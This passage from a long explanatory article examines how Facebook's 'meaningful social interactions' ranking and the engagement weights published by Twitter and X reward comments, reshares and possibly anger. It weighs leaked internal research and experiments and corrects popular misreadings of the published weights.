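Facebook started adjusting its use of MSI within months. Metz reports that by April 2018 MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and that by the end of September the company was mixing MSI with recommended video in 11 countries. Results were better elsewhere. According to Hagey and Horwitz, tests in August 2018 showed that the formula had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, although time on the platform declined. Time spent looking at the News Feed, which may be a narrower measure, had gone up, according to an internal note from November 2019. But by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

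In 2021, Facebook treated political posts differently. Cunningham and colleagues quote a statement that it had stopped ranking these posts higher based on predicted comments and shares, the two actions at the centre of the 2018 formula.

Much of the internal record is now public. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, published 37 of the leaked files, including several notes on how staff revised MSI. The company, by then renamed Meta, began to release more itself in June 2023. Clegg (2023), in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, announced 22 "system cards", public descriptions of how individual ranking systems work, along with a list of the predictions behind the Facebook feed. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the company would withhold some of the signals it uses to detect harmful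 content, to avoid helping people evade detection.

Meta's list of predictions shows that it now uses the prediction that someone will react angrily to lower a post's distribution rather than raise it. It uses predictions that someone will hide or report a post the same way. Meta still predicts downstream engagement in some form. Among the predictions it uses most often is how many more comments or replies a post will get if the viewer comments on it or shares it. It less often uses predictions of how many more shares and likes would follow if the viewer shared it. Meta also uses surveys to predict whether the viewer would find a post worth their time.

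Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a card updated on 24 June 2026, covers posts from the friends, pages and groups a user follows. Its examples of important predictions include whether someone will scroll past a post, open it in full screen, or follow a link and stay on the linked website. Another system, described in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, handles posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

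In these descriptions, Meta says that Facebook still predicts comments, but it doesn't say how many likes a comment is worth or give any other weights. Advice in 2026 to seek comments on Facebook because each one counts as 30 likes relies on a figure from the first half of 2018.

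## What did Facebook's own researchers find about anger and division?

Facebook's 2018 formula gave points for comments, reactions and reshares, whatever their tone. Some of the company's staff suspected that this helped angry and divisive posts, and much of what they wrote on the subject between 2016 and 2020 has since leaked. The leaks include an emailed complaint, interviews with political parties, statistical comparisons of posts, slides for executives and a few randomized experiments. Some of these are much better evidence about ranking than others.

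### Complaints from publishers and parties

In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that the most divisive content publishers made was going viral, which encouraged them to make more of it. Hagey and Horwitz report that his main example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. News videos and articles about self-care or animals had trouble getting noticed. Peretti blamed the MSI change and said BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

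Peretti relied on BuzzFeed's own numbers and on impressions of how other publishers were doing. BuzzFeed also had a grievance, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 from the previous six months. The email shows what one large publisher thought the formula rewarded, but not how the same post would have done under the old ranking.

Political parties in several countries told Facebook something similar, according to an internal report that two of its researchers wrote in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but used what worked. The researchers heard complaints like these in Taiwan and India too. Some European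 parties said they had even changed policy positions to do better on Facebook.

This evidence comes from interviews, and the 80% is a team's estimate of its own output. Parties also have an interest in blaming software for attacks they chose to make. Still, the people interviewed decided what to post, and what they admitted was unflattering. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but this doesn't settle whether the ranking was responsible. The period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking.

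People affected by a ranking change can also disagree about which side it helped. Republican leaders met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the new algorithm, and Donald Trump's former digital strategist, Brad Parscale, later called "healthy" a cover word for reducing the spread of conservative videos. Yet an outside study, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found that local Republican parties' posts may have doubled their total shares relative to local Democratic parties' posts by early 2019. The researchers thought ranking changes were a possible cause, but that the link was hard to confirm. The two accounts could both be true, since one concerns national campaign videos and the other local party posts.

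### A slide about the brain, and a figure about groups

Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, quote a slide from a 2018 internal presentation: "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". According to the presentation, if nobody intervened, Facebook would show users more and more divisive content to gain their attention and increase their time on the platform.

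The slide was a team's assessment, written to persuade senior executives. The quoted lines contain no measurement, and the warning is a prediction. It also fits poorly with the MSI change, which Facebook made that year expecting time spent to fall. Still, the slide shows that some employees, who had seen far more data than the company's critics, held much the same theory.

In a 2016 presentation, the Facebook researcher and sociologist Monica Lee reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of this activity came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

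Those features suggest groups to join. They don't order the posts in the News Feed, so the 64% figure isn't evidence about the weights on comments or reactions, and it dates from before MSI. It also doesn't show how many people would have found the groups anyway, or whether the tools promoted extremist groups more than others. The tools might also have produced 64% of joins to gardening groups. Either way, Facebook was helping these extremist groups grow. This could affect the feed indirectly, because once someone joins a group, its posts become candidates for that person's News Feed.

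### What went along with anger and resharing

Facebook data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab. Facebook then gave an angry reaction several times the weight of a like, so these posts must have gotten some extra points from the anger they caused. The number of extra points depended on how often people clicked "angry", which they rarely did.

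"Disproportionately" also doesn't mean "mostly". Reason (2021) points out that a video of police abusing someone, or news of a government suppressing protests, can cause justified anger. A feed that penalised every post that made people angry would hide posts like these.

Other researchers at the company wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In April 2019, one data scientist proposed that Facebook reduce the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. In a report from that December, quoted by CBS News, a researcher wrote that users were twice as likely to see reshared content as content from pages they had chosen to follow. People who commented to object to a post didn't know that the system counted this as meaningful engagement and would show them similar posts.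 The same researcher said that users had told Facebook what they wanted more of, and that the company had ignored them for "business reasons".

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal analysis that drew on Facebook users' opinions of posts. Users were more likely than average to call posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, "bad for the world", and less likely to call them "good for the world". In a 2019 analysis, posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality on Facebook's internal scale.

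Correlations like the last one can mislead, as Cunningham explains. Suppose a pool contains 100 posts of each of the four kinds below. The feed subtracts four points from the score of each poor-quality post, then shows every post that still scores at least 5.

| Kind of post | Points for predicted engagement | Quality penalty | Final score | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and engaging | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
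| Good and dull | 5 | 0 | 5 | Yes |
| Poor and engaging | 10 | −4 | 6 | Yes |
| Poor and dull | 5 | −4 | 1 | No |

In the pool, quality is unrelated to engagement, since half of the engaging posts and half of the dull ones are poor. Among the posts people see, half of the engaging ones are poor, but none of the dull ones are. Someone who studied only the posts people see would conclude that poor posts are more engaging, even though the penalty created the whole pattern. Facebook did use penalties like this, and it isn't clear whether the 2019 analysis covered all available posts or only those that users saw.

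The pattern is probably at least partly real, however. Staff from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had found large negative relationships between quality and engagement. They thought the evidence was often good enough to rule out this kind of error. They said the relationship was especially strong for posts with long chains of reshares.

Part of the explanation may be that Facebook's measures gave someone who reacted to 1,500 posts more influence on the system than someone who reacted to 15. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that the most active accounts were far more partisan on average than ordinary users. Some were on the site for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. So the apparent demand for divisive posts may have come partly from a small and unusual group rather than from users in general.

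In 2017 a team under Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, proposed a change called "Sparing Sharing" that would reduce the spread of posts favoured by these accounts. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, was concerned about its effect on publishers that simply had enthusiastic followers. Zuckerberg heard both sides and approved the change with its weighting cut by 80%.

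### What happened when staff changed the score

After the MSI change, Facebook kept some users on the earlier ranking for comparison. In a 2018 test of this kind, the new formula raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the changes and a group that had gone six months without them, although Zuckerberg had presented MSI as good for well-being. Facebook also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had gone down. Hagey and Horwitz don't mention a comparison group for those surveys, so something other than MSI could have been responsible.

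None of these results isolates the formula's effect on a particular kind of post. The tests of "downstream MSI", the points for comments and shares further along a chain of people, come much closer to doing so. When staff reduced these points for civic and health posts, less false content spread, and Facebook then adopted the change.

The formula had no specific weight for falsehood. If false posts lost ground when staff reduced the downstream part, then that part must have been helping them more than it helped other posts. The experiment therefore shows a learned reward for false content, but Hagey and Horwitz report neither its size nor any separate result for anger.

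Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change beyond civic and health posts and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where it was already making such changes. In an April 2020 memo, she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". She wrote that he was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

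That condition was hard to meet because the downstream part was meant to bring in comments and shares, which MSI counted. Stepanov's memo is one side's account of a meeting. It shows that a launch metric could stop staff from removing a learned reward even after they had found it, but not that Zuckerberg wanted false or angry posts.

Facebook's later *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* proposed a wider, month-long test on 4% of users in most of the countries outside the US at highest risk of violence. Three groups of 1% would each get a different change, and another 1% would serve as the control. For one group, Facebook would remove the downstream part for all posts, because its software for identifying civic posts missed many of them in these countries. The second group would see fewer posts that had been reshared at least twice. For the third, Facebook would slow down posts that were moving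 quickly along a chain.

The post announces the trial and gives no results, but staff described what earlier tests had found. They said that removing the downstream part had a "proven" effect on misinformation, and that the two limits on resharing had proven effects on inflammatory content as well. An employee said that Facebook had already used the limit on repeated reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory posts. A colleague asked whether the data linking long reshare chains to such posts came only from the US, and was told of some analysis for India and Indonesia.

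Other experiments added predictions of users' opinions of posts to the ranking score. In a 15-day test in 2020, using predictions of whether people would find a political post "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. Another experiment added a prediction of whether a user would dislike a post, based partly on clicks on the X in its corner. This reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8% to 10%, and people's ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%.

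An added penalty that reduces inflammatory posts can't prove that the original score favoured them. If people dislike inflammatory posts more than others, a penalty for predicted dislike will push those posts down even if the original score was neutral towards them. A limit on reshares can't prove it either. But if staff remove a positive term from the score and a kind of post declines, the term must have been favouring it.

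### The test that switched ranking off

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz reported the leaked results in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (2021), and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes that report at some length. Cunningham gives more figures for what appears to be the same test.

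| Measure | Change with ranking off |
|---|---|
| Posts that users hid | Up 50% |
| Posts from public pages users didn't follow | Doubled |
| MSI | Down about 20% |
| Time spent, after 10 days | Down 3%, and still falling |
| Views of political posts | Down 15% |
| Advertising revenue | Up |

Most of this evidence favours ranking. People interacted less and hid many more posts, which suggests that ranking had been filtering out posts they didn't want to see. The extra posts from public pages often appeared because a friend had commented on them. The researcher noted that Facebook normally reduced such posts "massively" because users complained about their quality.

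Kantrowitz reported that people scrolled through the feed for longer, looking for something interesting, and so saw more ads, but Cunningham reports that time spent fell. These could both be true if people scrolled for longer but spent less time on everything else. Techdirt argues that the higher revenue undermines the idea that Facebook ranks posts purely for profit. That may be right for the period of the test, but a feed that people use a little less each day could easily earn less over a year.

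The fall in views of political posts, by contrast, suggests that in early 2018 ranking was showing people more politics than a roughly time-ordered feed would have. In the 2020 experiment, however, moving people to a time-ordered feed raised the political share of what they saw by 15%, perhaps partly because Facebook had begun treating civic posts differently by then. Neither result measures how many angry posts people saw.

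Facebook also left some of the ranking on. It kept its integrity rules, its rules on variety, and a feature that moves a post back up when someone comments on it, so an angry argument could keep returning to the top in both groups.

Three months after the test began, an employee gave a presentation called "Is Ranking Good?" and answered "Probably". Cameron and colleagues report that the employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because people use Facebook less as soon as the company turns ranking off. The employee also described a drawback in how ranking affects people's friend lists. On a ranked feed, people have little reason to turn down a tiresome acquaintance's friend request, because the feed will hide most of what that person posts. They therefore accept more friends they don't care about. They then share fewer personal things, since the audience is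 no longer close, and bad content has more connections along which to spread.

This is a hypothesis, and colleagues disagreed with it in the comments. The employee was similarly tentative about harmful posts. Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users* quotes the employee as saying that ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic" to the extent that problematic content is more engaging, which it often is.

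If ranking encouraged people to collect hundreds of weak connections, a short test will make ranking look better than it is. People who lose ranking for ten days still have those connections, and now they see all of their posts. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects* (2023), a former employee of an unnamed social media company makes the same objection to a similar test there. People had spent years posting large amounts of mediocre material because ranking would pick out the best of it. Turning ranking off for a few users exposed them to this material, but much of it might never have been posted without ranking.

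### Is there a learned reward for anger in these findings?

None of the studies above compared posts that differed only in tone, or counted angry posts before and after a cut in the weight on comments, so none directly tested whether the feed rewarded anger. The downstream test showed a learned reward most clearly, but it measured false content.

Facebook came closest to testing anger itself in 2020, when it stopped counting angry reactions in its feed ranking. But this removed an explicit reward for those reactions, and Facebook changed other weights in the same round.

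The case for a learned reward rests on several separate findings. Angry reactions and reshares were both associated with toxic posts, Facebook gave points for both, and parties and publishers said that attacks brought them comments and reach. Together these findings make it likely that the 2018 score gave some advantage to posts that made people angry, at least in politics and news. They don't show how large that advantage was or whether it extended to the rest of the feed. The 2018 slide and the complaints are evidence of what people believed, and the figure on extremist groups concerns a different system.

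### Facebook's reply

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He said that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed, and Horwitz and Seetharaman note that Pew Research Center surveys show the same for the US. Later research gave the company more support. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) cites an experiment in which showing users less content from sources that shared their views had no detectable effect on polarization.

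These experiments are good evidence against the claim that Facebook's ranking caused political division. They don't rule out the narrower claim that the feed gave divisive posts more exposure, which could be true even if nobody's opinions changed. Cunningham and colleagues also warn against reading too much into such results, because the experiments compare individuals and would miss any effect through publishers.

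Facebook also argued that it had no reason to promote anger, because advertisers don't want to appear next to it. Cunningham, who has worked on these systems, agrees that offensive and hyper-partisan content causes friction with advertisers, as well as with app stores, regulators and employees. Platforms spend money and accept some loss of use to reduce that friction. This loss weakens Facebook's argument, because it means the content also helps to keep people on the platform. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they get closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. The argument about advertisers makes it hard to believe that executives set out to spread anger, but a feed can learn to reward anger without anyone intending it.

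The leaks were also selective, as critics complained. Haugen had worked on Facebook's Civic Integrity team and took a little over 1,300 documents, according to Gizmodo. A collection made by someone whose job was to deal with harm will probably contain more evidence of harm than a random sample would. But it also contained the ranking-off test, the case for ranking and the survey that found no loss of well-being. Selection is a serious problem for judging how often Facebook's research found harm. It matters less for the result of a particular randomized test, unless the company has another test that contradicts it.

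Facebook also pointed to changes it had made. Besides the downstream change, it promoted news that appealed to a broad range of users and penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false stories. Nick Clegg said in an interview transcribed by Media Matters that Facebook had permanently stopped recommending civic and political groups. In 2021, Facebook reduced the role of predicted comments and shares for political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw News Feed ranking, said the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for such sensitive subjects, which is close to what the company's data scientists had been writing since 2018.

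Facebook weakened some of the changes its staff proposed, such as Sparing Sharing, and never made others. Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that in blocking proposals he was trying to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process. But Gizmodo reports that the public relations department and the News Feed's policy team apparently stopped a fix for highly partisan content because they expected accusations of bias.

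Meta's changes since then have not all gone in the same direction. In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) studied more than five million posts from 40 news organizations, from a period when Meta deliberately ranked news and politics lower. In 2025 Meta switched off the system that limited the spread of viral hoaxes in the US, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*. Meta had found in its own analyses that the system could reduce the reach of such hoaxes by more than 90%.

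## What do the weights published by Twitter and X reward?

Facebook's point values became public through a leak. Twitter released its weights in the spring of 2023, along with much of its ranking code. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes this as the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. X published a second set of weights on 13 August 2026. Anyone can use the two sets to check the claim that a reply is worth a certain number of likes, and to partly check the claim that the feed rewards outrage.

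### The two lists

X had already released code twice in 2026, but without the weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers complained that the January release was of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works now. The August release was 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, expected people to be "fairly shocked" by how much the company was giving away, according to a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

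| Viewer's action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | Not listed |
| Quote | Not listed | 5 |
| Share by direct message | Not listed | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | Not listed | 20 |
| Follow the author | Not listed | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | Part of the −74 | −58.8 |
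| Block the author | Part of the −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2023 figures come from a file that Twitter kept with its machine-learning code. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the positive weights, and helloai's *x just open sourced its algorithm* gives the weight for reporting a post. Twitter used a single category for negative feedback, which covered muting, blocking and asking to see less of something. X now weights each of these separately, so the last few rows aren't exactly comparable. All the 2026 values in the table come from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (in Russian; the title means "copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

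Twitter revised its file soon after publishing it. An early commentary from NYU's CSMaP, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, put a reply at 27 retweets, while the revised file puts it at 13.5 retweets. The weight therefore seems to have halved within days, though Twitter may only have been correcting an out-of-date document. The number 27 still applies in the revised file, but as the ratio of a reply's weight to a like's.

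Neither list has an entry for anger, or for any other quality of a post. In 2023 Twitter explicitly rewarded conversation. A post scored higher if the viewer was likely to reply and higher still if the author was likely to respond to that reply, and the predicted response had more than five times the weight of the predicted reply. By August 2026 the entry for the author's response had been removed, the reply weight had fallen by almost two thirds, and the largest positive weight was on copying a post's link to send it to someone.

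A few smaller weights changed too, including the one for profile clicks. In 2023 Twitter gave a "good profile click" a weight of 12. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), an agency's guide for people who post, lists a profile click at zero in its table of August weights. The 2023 entry covered only some profile clicks, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but a post now gains nothing directly from getting people to click on its author's profile.

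### "Likes 30x, retweets 20x, replies 1x"

In the days after the 2023 release, people passed around a very different set of numbers. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, a blog post that collected early reactions, quotes one version in which each like gives a post a boost of 30, each retweet 20 and each reply only 1. It advised going after likes and retweets rather than replies.

A reply has 27 times the weight of a like in Twitter's file, but only one-thirtieth the weight of a like in the viral list. These ratios differ by a factor of 810, which is too much for the file and the list to be rough descriptions of the same calculation.

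Twitter ranked many posts twice. According to X's notes to the 2023 code, its search index found posts from accounts a user followed and ordered them with a "light ranker". These made up about half of the posts. A "heavy ranker", the large model that produces the forecasts in the score, then ranked the shortlist. The 30, 20 and 1 appear to be settings for the search index, where their names refer to the likes, retweets and replies a post already has. The heavy ranker uses the 0.5, 1 and 13.5 to multiply its forecasts of what one viewer will do.

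In the earlier example, the puppy photo has 900 likes and 10 replies, and the cycle lane complaint has 40 likes and 60 replies. If the search index simply multiplied those totals by the viral numbers, the photo would get 27,010 points and the complaint 1,260. Ana has a 4% chance of replying to the complaint and a 1% chance of replying to the photo. Counting her shares as reposts, the heavy ranker's 2023 weights would give the complaint 0.575 and the photo 0.195, so the complaint would come first in her feed, provided it had made the shortlist.

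pashanomics, in *Twitter Algorithm Review*, compares the system to a game in which a post has to pass several gates, each with its own criteria. On that view the viral advice could have been partly right, since a post with few likes might have failed at the first gate. But the shortlist had room for well over a thousand posts, so for most users a friend's post would probably have passed anyway. It is also doubtful that a plain sum decided even the shortlist. Li and Gao describe the light ranker as a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that learns its own numbers from data.

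### One report and 468 likes

The 2026 misreading used the correct list of weights, which gives a report −234 and a like 0.5. People divided one by the other, and within a day or so were writing that one report cancels 468 likes. On the day of the release, Malk told readers in the thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* that "One report can destroy your entire post".

X's engineers added a comment to the code on 14 August to correct this. As Antipov reports, they explain in the comment that each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. They add that a like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report.

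A report's negative weight is 468 times the size of a like's positive weight, but a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. For an average post and viewer, the report term is therefore less than 468 ÷ 1,000, or 0.468, of the size of the like term, so the chance of a report subtracts less than half of what the chance of a like adds.

Rare actions need large weights for the same reason. The average chances below are invented, but they keep reports more than a thousand times rarer than likes.

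| Action | Weight, August 2026 | Average chance | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.8% | +0.0040 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.08% | +0.0040 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.01% | +0.0020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.01% | −0.0043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0006% | −0.0014 |

With these chances, likes and replies contribute equally to an average post's score, although a reply has ten times the weight of a like. Copied links contribute half as much as likes, although a copied link has 40 times the weight of a like. If X gave a report the negative of a like's weight, reports would lower an average post's score by 0.000003 and would hardly ever change the order of a feed.

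A term's average size is not a full measure of its effect on the order, because a term changes the order only when it differs from post to post. Most posts have almost no chance of drawing a report, so the report term barely changes their scores. But if the model predicts that Ana is 50 times more likely than average to report a certain post, the large weight on reports lowers that post's score by 0.07, which is far more than all the positive terms in the table add up to.

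An actual report still affects ranking indirectly, as one more record from which the model learns. According to X's comment, it mainly affects what the system recommends to people who behave like the person who reported. X also says it counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the person came across the post in their home feed. A group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should therefore have much less effect on ranking than the viral version implied. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, cautions that a coordinated campaign could still influence moderation or other systems outside the formula.

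The popular claim that a copied link is worth 40 likes is the same mistake with a positive weight. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, summarises a Business Insider article by Truman Dickerson and concludes that the ranking model focuses mainly on driving shares. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from the weights. According to a comment in X's code, noted in *X published the real rules of reach*, each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people do it. Nobody outside the company can separate the two without knowing the average chance of each action, which X has described only loosely.

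Even writers who know that the system predicts reactions sometimes write as if it counted them. *X published the real rules of reach* explains the difference clearly, but a few paragraphs later it warns that one report or one mute "outweighs a big pile of likes".

### What has changed since August

X has kept adjusting the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December 2026, Mick traces the weight on "not interested" through successive releases.

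| Date | Weight on "not interested" |
|---|---|
| August 2026 | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Early December | −55.72 |

The weight on a like also rose over this period, from 0.5 to 0.708. "Not interested" therefore fell from 86 times the weight of a like in August to 79 times in December. A post that gets both likes and "not interested" clicks may be slightly better off than it was in August, even though the penalty for those clicks has grown by more than a quarter. A post that relies on replies is worse off, assuming the ordinary reply weight is still 5. The weight on a report hasn't changed, so the viral calculation, which divided it by the weight on a like, would have given about 331 likes in December instead of 468.

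In October, Elon Musk, X's owner, announced two changes to the recommendation system. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X was developing models to better predict how long people look at a post and whether they finish reading it, but that the effect on what users would see was uncertain.

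Viewing time already counted in August, with a weight of 0.004. This is the smallest positive weight on the list, but it multiplies a forecast in seconds, which can be much larger than a probability. If the model predicts that Ana will look at a post for ten seconds, that adds 0.04 to the score, as much as an 8% chance of a like. With the invented averages above, it would be ten times the like term. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the model may rescale its forecasts before the multiplication, so the real effect could be smaller. Still, dismissing viewing time because of its small weight would be the reverse of the mistake about reports.

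Better forecasts of viewing time could change the feed without any change in the weights. If the old model predicted ten seconds for every post, viewing time would add the same amount to each post's score without affecting their order. A model that predicts five seconds for one post and thirty for another creates a difference of 0.1 between their scores.

In 2023, Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently not using how long people pause on a post to rank it. He argued that ranking by such involuntary reactions amplifies trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never share. Predicting whether someone will finish reading a post might avoid some of that problem, since people rarely read to the end of something they're only staring at. It wouldn't help with very short posts, which people finish almost as soon as they see them.

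### What anger does to the score

Neither Twitter nor X put a weight on anger, so any reward for it in the score must be learned. The formula for pressure on a trait gives the size of that reward if the effects of anger on each forecast are known. Those effects aren't known for X, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that rewriting a post in an angry tone raises the chance of a reply by 2 percentage points and the chance of "not interested" by 0.2 points, and changes nothing else.

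| Weights | Effect through replies | Effect through "not interested" | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2023 | 13.5 × 0.02 = +0.270 | −74 × 0.002 = −0.148 | +0.122 |
| X, August 2026 | 5 × 0.02 = +0.100 | −43.2 × 0.002 = −0.086 | +0.014 |
| X, December 2026 | 5 × 0.02 = +0.100 | −55.72 × 0.002 = −0.111 | −0.011 |

The same change in tone earns a clear bonus in 2023, almost nothing in August 2026, and a small penalty by December, again assuming the ordinary reply weight has stayed at 5.

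Whether anger raises a post's score depends on how many extra replies it brings for each extra click on "not interested". In this example the ratio is ten to one. Anger raises the score when the ratio is above about 5.5 under the 2023 weights, 8.6 under the August 2026 weights and 11.1 under the December weights. These thresholds are more useful than the changes in score because they don't depend on the size of the invented effects. A two-point rise in replies is large on a platform where most chances are below 1%, but a rise of 0.02 points in replies and 0.002 in "not interested" would move the score in the same direction under each set of weights.

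The reward for anger did not necessarily fall by nine tenths between 2023 and August 2026. A gain of 0.014 could still move a post up many places if the other scores in the feed are close together. X also now uses a different model, so the forecasts have changed. In 2023, an angry post could also gain from the weight of 75 on replies that the author responded to. If anger raised the chance of such an exchange by 0.3 percentage points, as it might for an author who enjoys arguing, that would have added another 0.225.

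The example also leaves out most of the list, and a small change in the likelihood of a rare action can reverse the result. Under the August weights, anger no longer raises the score if it also makes a mute 0.023 points more likely. If anger makes people 0.1 points more likely to copy the link, perhaps to show a friend how outrageous the post is, the score gains 0.02. That more than doubles the August figure and turns the December penalty back into a bonus. An angry post that holds a viewer for five extra seconds gains the same amount from viewing time.

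### Do angry replies still pay?

Because X has lowered the weight on replies and raised the penalty for "not interested", provoking angry replies may no longer help posts from strangers rank higher. A stranger who picks fights now needs more replies than in 2023 to offset each irritated viewer, and may find it hard to get them.

X has also built labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click, which Mick describes. X says of the label for replies, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." An angry post with this label would lose everything it gained from replies but keep its penalty for "not interested". Mick couldn't confirm that the labels affect the ranking yet, because the last switch isn't in the public code. The labels also seem to concern posts that try to get a response, so they could miss a post that starts a furious argument without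 asking anyone to reply.

Mick also found a penalty that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it gets unusually many reposts for its likes (more than 7 per 100), or if its links draw an abnormal number of clicks. X calls this "negativity", and as of December it was switched off. The idea seems to be that people like what they agree with and repost what alarms them. The penalty would presumably also lower the scores of many useful warnings, such as a notice about a gas leak.

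X has moved the weights in the opposite direction for people who follow each other. In July 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a change to make these "mutuals" more visible to each other. Without data on mutuals, Bier said, the replies under a post had felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize", as quoted in Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026). Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, describes the change as a boost for people's replies in their friends' comment sections.

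The code published in August contains a related bonus for the main feed. When the viewer and the author follow each other, the weight on a reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. In the example above, anger would then add 0.400 to the score through replies and subtract 0.086 through "not interested", for a net gain of 0.314, more than twice the 2023 figure. With December's larger penalty, the net gain would still be 0.289, and anger would raise the score as long as it produced roughly three extra replies for each extra "not interested".

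A change meant to make X feel less combative also gave more weight to whatever friends reply to, including posts they argue about. Friends may well react to each other's anger with more sympathy and fewer clicks on "not interested" than other users do, and a sympathetic reply to someone furious about a cancelled train is hardly a social problem.

Some direct evidence about anger on X comes from *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), which reports on research that concluded that X drives engagement by getting users to fight in the replies. The article appeared five days after the weights, so the data must be older than the August release. The data are still relevant because X may have been using the weights for months before publishing them, but they can't show the effect of changes made since the data were collected. At present, the evidence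 doesn't support the claim that X has stopped rewarding angry replies. At most, the weights support the claim that X rewards angry replies from strangers less than it did.

Cutting the reply weight could reduce the reward for reliable news as well as for quarrels. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a third-party guide to the 2023 code, argues that controversial posts systematically outranked agreeable ones because replies far outweighed likes. Showing that would also require knowing how often each action happens and how many people click "not interested" on controversial posts, which the guide leaves out. People also reply to questions, jokes and good explanations. Li and Gao studied posts about the 2024 US election and found that, among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46% of the reactions to tweets linking to high-credibility sources and 33% for those linking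 to low-credibility sources. In their simulation, adjusting the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it.

### Adjustments after the sum

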